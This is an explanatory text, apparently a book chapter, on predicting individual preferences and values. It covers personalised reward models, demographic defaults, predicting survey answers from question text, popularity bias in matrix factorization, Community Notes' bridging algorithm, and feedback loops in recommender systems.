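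An adaptive questionnaire can still miss what matters to someone. It chooses questions by how well they locate a person on the factors it already has, so it does not favor questions about concerns those factors leave out. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of research on voting and representation, notes that whoever writes the questions decides which political disagreements count. It also reports that seemingly small design choices can substantially change Smartvote's recommendations.

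### Reward models that learn from a few choices

Starting every new person at the average is simple, but another starting point might make it easier to learn from their first few answers. Meta-learning searches for such a starting point by training on people whose answers we already have. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, applied it to a personalised reward model, a weighted sum of two shared rewards. Their method treats each user in the training data as new, adjusting the shared starting weights using a tenth of that user's choices and testing the adjusted weights on the rest. If the predictions are poor, it changes the starting weights and the shared rewards so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. It also puts more emphasis on users whose choices are hard to predict.

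The gains for new users were small. On PRISM, the meta-learned model predicted 64.9% of their choices, compared with 64.2% for a single model for all users built on the same reward model. Using a newer reward model raised the meta-learned model's accuracy to 65.2%. On a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, where each new user supplied 50 choices, the meta-learned model reached 69.0% and the single model 67.8%. The starting point did matter, since accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the single model, when the researchers trained each user's weights independently from scratch.

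*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains with a language model that writes a short description of a user from their past choices. The model then turns the description into criteria for the current request and scores the answers against them. The researchers trained versions given one to four past choices per user and tested them on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems.

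| Past choices per user | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 64.6 |
| 3 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 72.5 |

A reward model trained on everyone's choices, with no personal information, scored 67.2% on the same benchmark. The personalised model was therefore less accurate than this general model when it had only one or two of a person's choices. The eight-point jump at the third choice is surprising, because each extra choice should normally help less than the one before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it takes three choices to see a consistent pattern. Chance may also have contributed, as each figure has a standard error of about two points.

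Their system can also use data from similar users, much as collaborative filtering does. It sorts users into 50 groups and scores each answer partly as the new user's nearest neighbours would. Averaging 16 scores based on the user's own choices with eight based on neighbours raised accuracy to 75.9%. But averaging 32 scores based only on the user's own choices gave 75.6%, so most of the gain may have come from averaging out noise in the model's scoring. Scores based only on neighbours gave 66.9%, about the same as the model for everyone.

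*PerSPL* (October 2026) tries another way to make up for scarce answers. Its reward model predicts which of two unlabelled responses a user would prefer, and is then trained on these predictions along with the user's real choices. It had the highest average accuracy among the methods tested on four benchmarks. But the predictions depend on the same few answers, so an early error about a user's preferences can spread into the extra data.

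There is still a lot of room for improvement. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark from pairs of good answers in which only one answer meets a particular user's criteria. The best frontier model scored below 76% in every subject area.

### Demographic defaults and stereotypes

Before someone has answered any questions, a system may have only facts such as their age, country or religion. It could then start from their group's average instead of the whole population's, which helps people who are typical of the group. If the person's factor and the group's average are both 0.5, the first estimate is exactly right, whereas an estimate that starts from the population's average of zero would reach only 0.25 after four answers.

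For other people, a group default delays learning. Suppose Hanna belongs to the same group but answers every question one point below the population's average. With a penalty of 4, her estimates would be:

| Answers from Hanna | Starting from the population | Starting from her group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 16 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

After one answer, the group default still puts Hanna on the wrong side of the average. The problem is worse in more uniform groups, because a smaller variance justifies a larger penalty. Hanna would then have to give more answers than other people do before the system stopped treating her as a typical member.

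People may reasonably object to predictions based on group membership even if they improve average accuracy. Recommending old films to someone because they are older may waste their evening. Attributing a view on abortion to Hanna because of her religion is more serious, because it treats her as just an example of her group when she may have thought hard about the question, and perhaps suffered for disagreeing with the group.

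Demographics also seem to improve accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model different information about PRISM users and asked it to predict their choices. It was right 52.0% of the time with no information, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with past choices. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' survey results, in which demographics barely improved on guessing the most common answer. Asking someone even a few well-chosen questions is usually better than relying on a demographic default. A system that can't ask should at least treat the default as very uncertain.

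### Predicting answers to questions nobody was asked

The most detailed test of new questions is in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, by the sociologists Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee. They used the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, a series of 33 rounds of interviews, each with different people. About two-thirds of the 3,699 questions were about attitudes, and most of the others were about behaviour.

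Their model represents each question, respondent and year with 50 numbers. The numbers for respondents and years start out random, and the model learns them from the survey, as in matrix factorization. The numbers for a question come from its wording. Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, turns the question into a long list of numbers, which a small trainable layer reduces to 50. Alpaca itself stays unchanged. As with personalised reward models, working from the text lets the model handle questions that nobody has answered.

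The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub>, and passes it through three "cross layers":

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

The program learns the weights *W<sub>l</sub>* and *b<sub>l</sub>*, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The first layer can multiply a respondent's number by a question's number, as a dot product does. Each later layer can multiply in one more number, so the model can learn that a certain kind of person answered a certain kind of question differently in a certain period. Three ordinary neural network layers then turn the result into the probability of a positive answer.

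Kim and Lee tested the model in three ways, each time hiding about a tenth of the data. They first hid scattered answers, then all the answers to a question in a particular year, and finally all the answers to a question in every year.

| Hidden answers | AUC, Kim and Lee's model | AUC, matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| A question in a given year | 0.862 | 0.807 |
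| A question in every year | 0.701 | – |

When the missing answers were scattered, the language model added very little, because other people's answers already showed how each question related to the rest. It added more when a whole year of answers was missing. Adding the question text to matrix factorization didn't produce the same benefit, so the rest of the model's design probably mattered too.

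Because the model predicted missing years well, Kim and Lee could use it to estimate past opinion. The General Social Survey asked one question about same-sex marriage only between 2006 and 2018. Their estimates for earlier years closely tracked other organisations' polls, which went back to 1992. But the model had learned from the later answers. Someone in 1975 trying to predict opinion on same-sex marriage would have faced the third and much harder task.

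Even the AUC of 0.701 for that task probably overstates how well the model distinguishes individuals, because it pools all the questions and so rewards knowing which statements most people accept. This effect can be large. When Kim and Lee gave the model the wrong respondents' numbers in the missing-year test, AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.720, but with the wrong questions' numbers it fell to 0.509, no better than guessing. The model therefore reached 0.72 mostly by using information about the question rather than the person.

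The model also often misjudged overall opinion on new questions. Its estimates of the share of people giving a positive answer were within five percentage points of the true figure 92% of the time in the scattered test, 74% in the missing-year test and 17.5% in the new-question test.

A larger language model might do better. Alpaca beat the much smaller RoBERTa, which scored 0.573 on new questions. Kim and Lee also prompted GPT-4o with a person's demographics and their answers to the ten questions most correlated with the new one. GPT-4o predicted 70.3% of answers correctly, compared with 67.2% for their own model. But nobody could calculate those correlations for a question that had never been asked, so this comparison favours GPT-4o. All these language models are old by the standards of late 2026.

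Again, including demographics in training didn't noticeably improve the model, so Kim and Lee left out all but political ideology and party. The model understated how much people differed within most demographic groups, and it was less accurate for racial minorities and people with less education.

Kim and Lee chose the new questions at random, so the training data often still had questions on related subjects. They warn that their results don't show how well the model would do on a subject the survey had never covered.

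### Questions that resemble old ones

A model might do well on a new question only because the question resembles an old one. In October 2026, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared language models with text matching. They gave the models 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to 22 questions about automated cars or 21 about light electric vehicles, and had them predict the rest.

The baselines predict a person's answers by comparing sentences, without using any knowledge of vehicles or people. They combine each question and possible answer into a sentence, turn the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose the answer whose sentence is closest to one made from the person's earlier answers. If someone has said that automated cars would be useful, a baseline predicts that they would agree with a similar statement about usefulness.

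On automated cars, all three language models beat the better baseline at every share of answers tested. On light electric vehicles, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat that baseline with 50% and 80% of the answers, GPT-5.6 Luna did so only with 50%, and Mistral 4 Small never did. With 20% of the answers, about four per person, none of them clearly beat simple text matching.

The researchers suggest that the models may have known more about the first subject because its data are public and it is a popular research topic, whereas the data on light electric vehicles are not online. If so, language models do worst when a subject is new and the person has said little, which is when we would most want their help. The study is too small to confirm this, and both surveys were about attitudes to vehicles, not moral views.

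A person's answers to similar questions can help predict their answer to a new one. If someone thinks lying to a friend is wrong, it is reasonable to predict that they also object to deceiving a colleague. However, text similarity can't show which differences between two cases a person would find important. Two questions about ending life support could differ only in whether the patient had asked for it, which would settle the matter for some people and be irrelevant to others.

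### Moral questions without settled answers

A new technology can raise moral questions that no survey has covered. Suppose a company starts selling talking imitations of people's dead parents. A language model could relate this to existing questions about privacy, mourning, honesty or trust in business, but it would have to guess which of these will divide people. If opinion follows religious belief, a model with data on how religious each person is may predict their answers well. If opinion depends on something no earlier question measured, a person's earlier answers can't show where they stand, however well the model interprets the new question.

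A more basic difficulty is that the answer may not exist yet. In Kim and Lee's tests, people had answered the hidden questions, so each prediction was right or wrong. When few people have thought about an issue, a prediction can at best forecast their first reaction, and presenting that forecast as what a person believes would be misleading. Kim and Lee advise against using such predictions directly in high-stakes decisions about individuals.

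Asking people works much better for a new question than for a new person, because we can ask hundreds of people one question, but few people will answer hundreds. The shrinkage formula also applies to new questions. If we already know people's factors, their average square is 1, and the penalty is again 4, then 96 answers bring the estimate of a new question's factor 96% of the way to its true value. The sample should be random, because the first people to volunteer an opinion about a new technology may be unusual.

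The survey data suggest that even one round of answers can help a lot. For questions that appeared in only one year of the training data, Kim and Lee's estimates of public opinion in other years were off by about five percentage points on average. Answers about a new moral issue may go out of date sooner, as people hear arguments they hadn't considered and political parties take sides. Repeating the question, with "I haven't decided" among the options, would show how many people have an opinion to predict.

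## Popularity bias and minority values

Popularity bias is a system's tendency to favour what most people like beyond what the individual's own preferences warrant. A system that knows little about a person has good reason to predict that they are like everyone else, but it becomes a problem when the system keeps doing so after the person has given plenty of evidence that they aren't.

To find popularity bias, we have to check whether predictions still lean towards the majority's views for people whose answers already show that they differ from the majority. Recommending popular things isn't biased in itself, because if nine in ten people like a film, an accurate recommender will predict that most people like it. Shrinking predictions towards the average isn't necessarily biased either, since it reduces errors when answers are scarce.

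Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained matrix factorization on data from the Chinese review site Douban. The most popular 20% of items made up 86.3% of people's interactions but 99.7% of the model's recommendations. Some of this increase would happen even if the model made the best possible use of its data, so simply counting popular recommendations can mislead. If 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nothing in the data separates the two groups, the best single recommendation for everyone is A. More information about individuals would fix that, but popularity bias can also arise when the system has everybody's answers.

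An item on Douban is popular if many people have interacted with it, but most questions in a value survey get a similar number of answers, so "popular" instead describes an answer that many people give. A survey therefore has few of the barely rated items that recommenders struggle with. This may be why matrix factorization did better than four other methods at finding the less common answers to some World Values Survey questions. However, a model with few factors can still represent widely shared patterns and leave out rare ones.

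### How popularity gets into the factors

We can split any table of scores into a sum of simple patterns, each with one number per person and one per item. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries in the table. The sum of the *k* strongest patterns is the best approximation of the table possible with *k* patterns.

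Lin and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three datasets and split the predicted scores in this way. In every case, each item's value in the strongest pattern was almost exactly proportional to its popularity, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means exactly proportional. In models with fewer factors, this pattern dominated more and the recommendations favoured popular items more. Training made the problem worse because gradient steps learn the strongest pattern first, and the weaker ones may still be far too small when training stops.

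*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains why the factors of popular items point in similar directions. The usual training method for clicks moves an item's factors towards those of each person who chose it. A popular item has a large and varied audience, so these movements average out to the direction of the typical user. A niche item's factors move less, and towards those of its own small audience. A person's factors then have to represent both what that person likes and how much they follow popular taste. Someone who loves obscure films but has also watched a few hits can get high predicted scores for hits in general.

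*Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) shows that having too few factors also limits the rankings a model can produce. With one factor and no offsets, everyone with a positive factor gets the same ranking, and everyone with a negative factor gets the reverse. In practice, one ranking puts the most popular items first and the other puts the least popular first.

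With a second factor, the model can express more tastes, but still not all of them. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders. If we plot each person as a point on a plane, using their two factors as coordinates, the people for whom two given items have equal predicted scores lie on a line through the origin. Four items make six pairs, and six lines divide the plane into at most 12 sectors, each with its own order. So at least half of the 24 orders can't be anyone's predicted ranking, whatever people's real tastes are.

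Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, measured which items lose the most accuracy when a model keeps only the strongest patterns. Their data recorded how often 1,867 users of the music site LastFM played their favourite artists, from a set of 1,529 artists. Halving the error took an average of 78 patterns for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. They point out that this can happen even if no data are missing. Very popular artists had a different problem, because some of the strongest patterns described only one artist and gave no clue to what else that artist's fans might like.

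### Two people whom one factor misses

Suppose ten people have judged four items. A score of 1 means that they like an item and 0 means that they don't.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eight people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two people | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table contains two patterns, each a block of ones. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which for a block of ones is the square root of the product of the number of people and the number of items. This is √(8 × 2) = 4 for the majority and √(2 × 2) = 2 for the minority. The squares of these values, 16 and 4, add up to 20, the number of ones in the table.

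A model with one factor and no offsets keeps only the stronger pattern. It captures 80% (16/20) of the sum of the squared entries and gets 36 of the 40 cells right. All four errors are in the answers of the two people in the minority. The model predicts 0 for everything they were asked about, although they answered as many questions as everyone else. If the system breaks ties by popularity, it will recommend A or B to them.

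A second factor solves this only if the penalty on large factors is mild. When the table is complete, the penalty *λ* in the fitting formula reduces each singular value by *λ*, down to a minimum of zero. The same penalty therefore does more damage to the weaker pattern:

| *λ* | Majority's predicted score for A and B | Minority's predicted score for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
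| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

With *λ* = 2, the model still ranks the majority's items correctly but loses the minority's pattern completely. The extra caution is partly justified, because a pattern in the answers of two people is more likely to be a coincidence than a pattern in the answers of eight. But the formula treats a coincidence and a small group's firm convictions the same way.

Adding item offsets to the model removes each item's average score, which is 0.8 for A and B and 0.2 for C and D. This leaves (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) for each person in the majority and (−0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8) for each person in the minority. The second row is −4 times the first, so a single factor now describes everyone exactly.

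A minority that takes the opposite side from the majority is fairly easy to represent. The model is more likely to miss a minority whose views don't line up with the main division, like the Americans in the 2016 opinion survey who don't follow party lines and showed up only in the third and fourth factors.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of the example without offsets. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

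- People rate items truthfully, no rating is negative, and everyone likes something.
- The majority and the minority like entirely different items, and each group gives 0 to the other's.
- The weakest pattern within the majority is stronger than the strongest pattern within the minority.
- The system drops all patterns below a cut-off that lies between those two strengths, and breaks ties in favour of popular items.

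Everyone in the majority then gets their favourite item, and everyone in the minority gets a popular item that they value at 0. A cut-off of 3 would produce this outcome in the example.

The assumption about the weakest majority pattern is hard to meet because real majorities are varied. If four of the eight people liked only A and the other four liked only B, each half would have a singular value of 2, the same as the minority's, and the theorem would no longer apply. A group's strength depends on how many items its members agree on as well as on its size. Two people who like the same eight items have a singular value of 4, the same as eight people who like the same two.

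The effect seems to persist even when the assumptions don't hold exactly. Fedorova and colleagues also trained a language model to recommend books using data from Goodreads, where readers' tastes overlap. The model still mostly recommended popular books to readers who preferred niche ones.

### Rare preferences in personalised reward models

A personalised reward model should help people with unusual preferences more than anyone. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAFO* with simulated users. In their version of the DSP benchmark, each question comes with five answers in different styles, and each of 500 users always prefers one style. They assigned the academic style to 60% of the users, the business style to 25%, and the literary, entertaining and plain styles to 5% each. The model had to predict which of two answers a user would prefer.

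| Method | Correct for minority styles (%) | Correct for majority styles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| P-RLHF | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF, with extra weight on minority users | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| P-RLHF, with further training on minority users only | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so VPL did much worse than guessing for minority users, probably because it predicted the majority's taste for them. A model that ranked the styles by popularity for everyone would get a minority user's preference wrong whenever the other answer was academic or business-like, which is half the time. It would also get about half of the remaining comparisons wrong, for an accuracy of about 25%. The problem is hard to see in VPL's overall accuracy of 70% because 85% of the users prefer a majority style.

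Most of the difference between VPL and PAFO comes from how the model represents users. P-RLHF learns a separate list of numbers for each user and gives it to the language model along with the question. This alone raised accuracy for the minority to 69.7%. PAFO builds on P-RLHF and raises that accuracy another five points without making predictions worse for the majority. In one case, a simulated user with literary tastes asked for three things needed for a successful job hunt and preferred an answer in rhyming verse. P-RLHF scored the verse well below a plain answer, while PAFO scored it slightly above.

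The results were similar on the other benchmark, Personal-LLM, where 100 simulated users each gave different weights to the scores of ten existing reward models. The minority were the 15% of users whose choices the others agreed with least. VPL was right 50.3% of the time for the minority and 86.7% for the rest, while PAFO was right 75.0% of the time for the minority and 91.1% for the rest.

Both benchmarks measure preferences between responses, and neither involves real users or moral convictions. Real people with rare preferences may be harder to identify, because they are less consistent than a simulated user who always wants the same style. The closest evidence about values is that Kim and Lee's survey model was less accurate for racial minorities, but belonging to a demographic minority isn't the same as having rare opinions.

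### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give the minority more weight when fitting the model. In the ten-person example, counting each of the two people in the minority four times would raise their singular value to √(8 × 2) = 4, equal to the majority's. Counting them five times would make a one-factor model keep their pattern and drop the majority's. When there are too few factors, reweighting only changes who gets the bad predictions. Zhao and colleagues found a milder trade-off on DSP, where extra weight raised accuracy by three points for the minority and lowered it by two for the majority.

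We can also reweight items. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad gave less popular artists more weight, which produced better recommendations than the standard method. Their method addresses a bias that can exist even in a complete table, whereas inverse-propensity weighting, which looks similar, corrects for missing answers. Both can make predictions noisier.

Adding factors lets a model represent more minority patterns. On a dataset of songs, Ohsaka and Togashi found that the model with the most accurate rankings also had the least popularity bias. On MovieLens, popularity bias was lowest with 512 factors, but accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024. They also found pairs of models that were nearly equal in accuracy but differed greatly in the variety of their recommendations, so a developer who checks only accuracy could unknowingly choose the less varied one. Larger models take more storage and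 computing, and a survey with 40 questions can't support hundreds of factors.

Lin and colleagues instead penalise the strongest pattern, so that weaker ones have more influence on the ranking. This reduced popularity bias and improved recommendations on their datasets. Using this method to predict values would be riskier, because the strongest pattern may reflect real agreement. If nearly everyone condemns cruelty to children, weakening that pattern would make people look more divided than they are.

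Training a separate model for each group avoids the competition between them. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained further on minority users was the most accurate for those users, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 49.4%. A system that used separate models would also need to know which group each new user belonged to. PAFO avoids this by combining them:

1. Train a personalised model on everyone's choices, which mostly reflect the majority.
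2. Train copies of it further on each minority group's choices.
3. Train a single model to match the first model's predictions for majority users and the specialised models' predictions for minority users, while also fitting everyone's real choices.

Training requires group labels, even though the final model doesn't. Zhao and colleagues knew who preferred which style because they had assigned the styles. With real people, we would have to find the groups in the data or rely on demographics, which can bring back stereotypes.

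Users can also try to fix the problem themselves. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, members of the majority can lift a niche item's pattern above the cut-off by rating the item more highly than they really value it. The item's fans then get the recommendations they want, and nobody else's get worse. In their survey of 100 platform users, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In a value survey, the same tactic would mean people giving false answers about their beliefs.

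A calibrated list includes different kinds of items in proportion to how much a person likes each kind. Someone who watches 70% dramas and 30% documentaries would get three documentaries in a list of ten, even if the ten items with the highest predicted scores were all dramas. Some items on the list would then have lower predicted scores than the ones they replace. Calibration works for a list, but a system that has to give a single answer to a moral question can't split that answer 70 to 30.

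In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) apply calibration to a population by training several reward functions so that, for any two responses, the share of functions that prefer one matches the share of people who do. If 20% of people prefer the less popular response, about 20% of the functions (counted by weight) should prefer it too. They prove that a fairly small set of functions can match people's preferences well, although finding a perfect match can be computationally intractable.

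This keeps a minority's share from disappearing, but it doesn't show who belongs to the minority. Suppose half the population says yes to each of two questions. The same people may have said yes both times, or everyone who said yes to one may have said no to the other. The shares are identical in both cases, so they can't help us predict a person's second answer from their first. Halpern and colleagues also show that we can remove the functions that disagree most with the population with a limited loss of calibration. This could filter out dangerous views, but also those of a small and harmless minority.

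### Agreement across viewpoints on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a factor model to stop a one-sided majority from getting its way. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\hat r_{u,n} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

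This is matrix factorization with a single factor and offsets *i<sub>u</sub>* and *i<sub>n</sub>*. The factor largely corresponds to left-right politics. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main model approves a note if its offset *i<sub>n</sub>* is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks. X then shows the note to everyone.

Suppose 80 left-wing raters, with a factor of −1, and 20 right-wing raters, with a factor of 1, rate two notes. For all of them, *μ* + *i<sub>u</sub>* is 0.3. Ignoring the penalty on large numbers, the model would fit these values:

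| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average rating, all | Offset *i<sub>n</sub>* | Factor *f<sub>n</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The notes have the same average rating, but only the bridging note meets the threshold. The real penalty makes the rule stricter because it is five times as strong for offsets as for factors. The model therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and the note's offset reflects only what remains, so an extra "helpful" rating from someone on the note's own side can lower its offset.

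This differs from predicting what one person values. A recommender would use the whole formula, which predicts that left-wing raters will give the partisan note a 1, and would show them that note. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) make this distinction in *Two Fault Lines*, where a recommender gives people the items closest to their own position, while bridging rewards agreement between people who hold different positions. When X chooses notes, it leaves out *f<sub>u</sub> f<sub>n</sub>*, the only part of the formula that describes how well a person and a note match.

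We could use the same rule to find moral statements that people on both sides accept, but not to predict whether Ana thinks assisted dying should be legal. A statement that one side rejects would get a low offset even if the other side held it sacred. The rule prevents both the 80 left-wing raters and the 20 right-wing raters from publishing a note without support from the other group.

There is good evidence that published notes reduce resharing of misleading posts. Laprevotte cites studies in which the reduction was 45 to 62%. But X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. It publishes a much larger share of notes on subjects where the political sides agree. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27% of notes about scams and 7% of notes about immigration.

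Some notes fail because they have too few ratings. The penalty has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit, so a note whose ratings are 0.5 above the baseline needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold. Laprevotte estimated that a third of the notes that failed only on the threshold had good enough ratings but too few of them. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings. AI accounts now write many of the notes, though people still rate them. The AI accounts' share of notes rated helpful peaked at 59% in May 2026, according to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

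A shortage of ratings can look like bias against a small group. X published 7.8% of the Community Notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the overall median. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, which suggests that Greek notes were published less often mainly because they had fewer raters.

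They also tested whether one factor is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings. A second factor reduced the error on held-out ratings by 6%, and a third by only 0.3%. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. When they estimated raters' factors from eight other topics, the second factor also helped predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. It therefore reflects something about raters that carries over between topics, but the researchers couldn't confirm that this was institutional trust.

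X's model has only one factor, so it can't represent this second disagreement. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the political sides, X published 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding a second factor wouldn't be enough to get the furthest notes published, because their offsets were low in the two-factor model too, and some may have been less helpful. But a one-factor model loses the information that raters at one end of the second axis found them helpful. With that information, X could make its rule stricter by requiring agreement on both axes, or more permissive by accepting agreement on either.

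## Filter bubbles and feedback loops

Popularity bias can arise in a fixed dataset, but a recommender in use also affects the data it learns from. People respond to what it shows them, and it uses their responses to choose what to show next. The best-known worry about this feedback loop is the filter bubble, in which a system narrows what a person sees by selecting content to fit its estimate of their preferences.

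The activist Eli Pariser coined the term in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In an extract published as *Cause for Concern*, Pariser describes personalised websites as "prediction engines" that guess what each person will do and want next. Someone who buys a partisan newspaper knows roughly what slant to expect, and other readers get the same slant. According to Pariser, a person in a filter bubble is alone in it, can't see how the system chose what to show, and never chose to enter.

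### Echo chambers, polarisation and homogenisation

An echo chamber is a media environment that amplifies a person's views and shields them from rebuttal. People can build one themselves by choosing one-sided sources. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review, treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. It points out that data from one platform can't show that someone is in an echo chamber, because a person with a one-sided Twitter feed may also watch the BBC.

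Polarisation concerns people's attitudes, not what they see. It can mean that people disagree more about political issues (ideological polarisation) or dislike the other side more (affective polarisation). A filter bubble could cause either, but someone whose feed has narrowed to cooking videos won't necessarily become more partisan.

Homogenisation means that people become more alike, which is nearly the opposite of Pariser's fear that filters pull them apart. Either can happen when people read about fewer subjects. Suppose Ana and Ben each read about ten subjects and have five in common. If both end up reading only about football, they have become more alike. If Ana ends up reading only about football and Ben only about opera, their ranges have narrowed just as much, but they have nothing in common.

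Studies of filter bubbles often measure different things under the same name. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, 2024) examines definitions, measurements and context to explain why researchers still disagree about whether echo chambers and filter bubbles exist.

### How a loop can hide a preference

Suppose Ines likes 60% of articles about topic A and 60% of articles about topic B. A news app shows her one of each. She happens to like the article about A and dislike the one about B. From then on, the app always shows the topic with the higher average. After 100 more articles, we would expect its records to look like this:

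| | A: liked / shown | A: average | B: liked / shown | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 articles | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| After 102 articles | 61 / 101 | 0.60 | 0 / 1 | 0 |

Topic A's average can never fall to zero, because it includes one article that Ines liked. The app therefore never shows her B again and cannot detect that she likes both topics equally. For someone with Ines's tastes, the chance of liking the first article and disliking the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. The reverse is equally likely, so 48% of such people would lose one of the topics after two articles.

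More data improve the estimate for A but not for B. A test on recorded responses wouldn't reveal the problem, because nearly all of them are about A. Inverse-propensity weighting can't fix it either, because the chance of seeing a new response to B is now zero. Other people's responses could help if they showed that people who like A usually like B too. But if the app treated everyone this way, few people would have seen enough of both topics to reveal that pattern.

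In this example, Ines's tastes stay the same and only the app's estimate is wrong, but repeated exposure could also change her tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item is a number *μ*, and who clicks on it with probability *σ*(*μ*), where *σ* is the function that turns scores into probabilities in item response theory. In the simplest case, interest rises by a small amount *δ* each time the user clicks on the item and falls by *δ* each time the user ignores it. At an interest of 0, a rise and a fall are equally likely. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by 0.46*δ* on average, and a small early rise therefore tends to lead to further rises.

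Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item moves to an extreme if the system keeps showing it and the user's reactions meet certain conditions. The main condition is that high interest rises further and low interest falls further, on average, by at least some minimum amount, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who gets bored with a topic after seeing a lot of it doesn't meet this condition, and we can't learn from the theorem how many people do meet it.

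More surprisingly, interests in their simulations drifted to extremes fastest when the system knew them exactly, more slowly when it had to learn them from clicks, and slowest when it recommended at random. An accurate system quickly finds items the user will respond to, and the responses strengthen the interest. Better prediction therefore makes this kind of loop worse, although it would have helped Ines.

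### Simulations of repeated training

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports an influential early simulation of a full feedback loop. Each of 100 simulated users had fixed tastes and chose one item at a time, based on what the user knew about the items and how high the system had ranked them. Some systems trained only once, while others retrained after every round on all the users' choices so far.

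The researchers paired each user with the user the system rated most similar, and measured the overlap in what the two had chosen. The overlap is the number of items both chose divided by the number either chose, so two people who each chose ten items, with five in common, have an overlap of 5/15, or 33%. Some overlap is good, because people with similar tastes should choose similar things. The researchers therefore compared it with the overlap that ideal recommendations, based on users' true tastes, would produce.

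With a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, every system except random recommendation pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept rising without making users better off. Users who got less value from their choices generally had more overlap with their neighbours. Because tastes were fixed, the loop made users' behaviour more alike than their tastes were.

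Later simulations started from real data and tested whether each person's own range narrows. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that recommendations made individual shoppers' purchases more diverse while concentrating total sales on fewer products. The group revised the finding about individual diversity in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which simulated two years of choices by 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. It tested eight recommenders, each retrained every month, and varied the adoption rate from 0 to 100%. The adoption rate is the chance that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

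At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations mostly had more diverse consumption than those who relied on them less. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual diversity fell with every recommender in both datasets. They conclude that comparing end points had created the illusion of a gain.

That conclusion seems too strong. Diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where users never follow a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the only cause. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were things that they or other people had already consumed often, which is enough to narrow their choices. The measure may also contribute. It is based on how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they have consumed, so someone who has bought ten things once each gets a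 perfect score, which drops when they buy one of them again. To find the effect of recommendations, we have to compare people who follow them with people who don't, and the followers still did better on diversity. The study does show that we can't tell from a comparison at one moment whether the range of what people consume is growing or shrinking.

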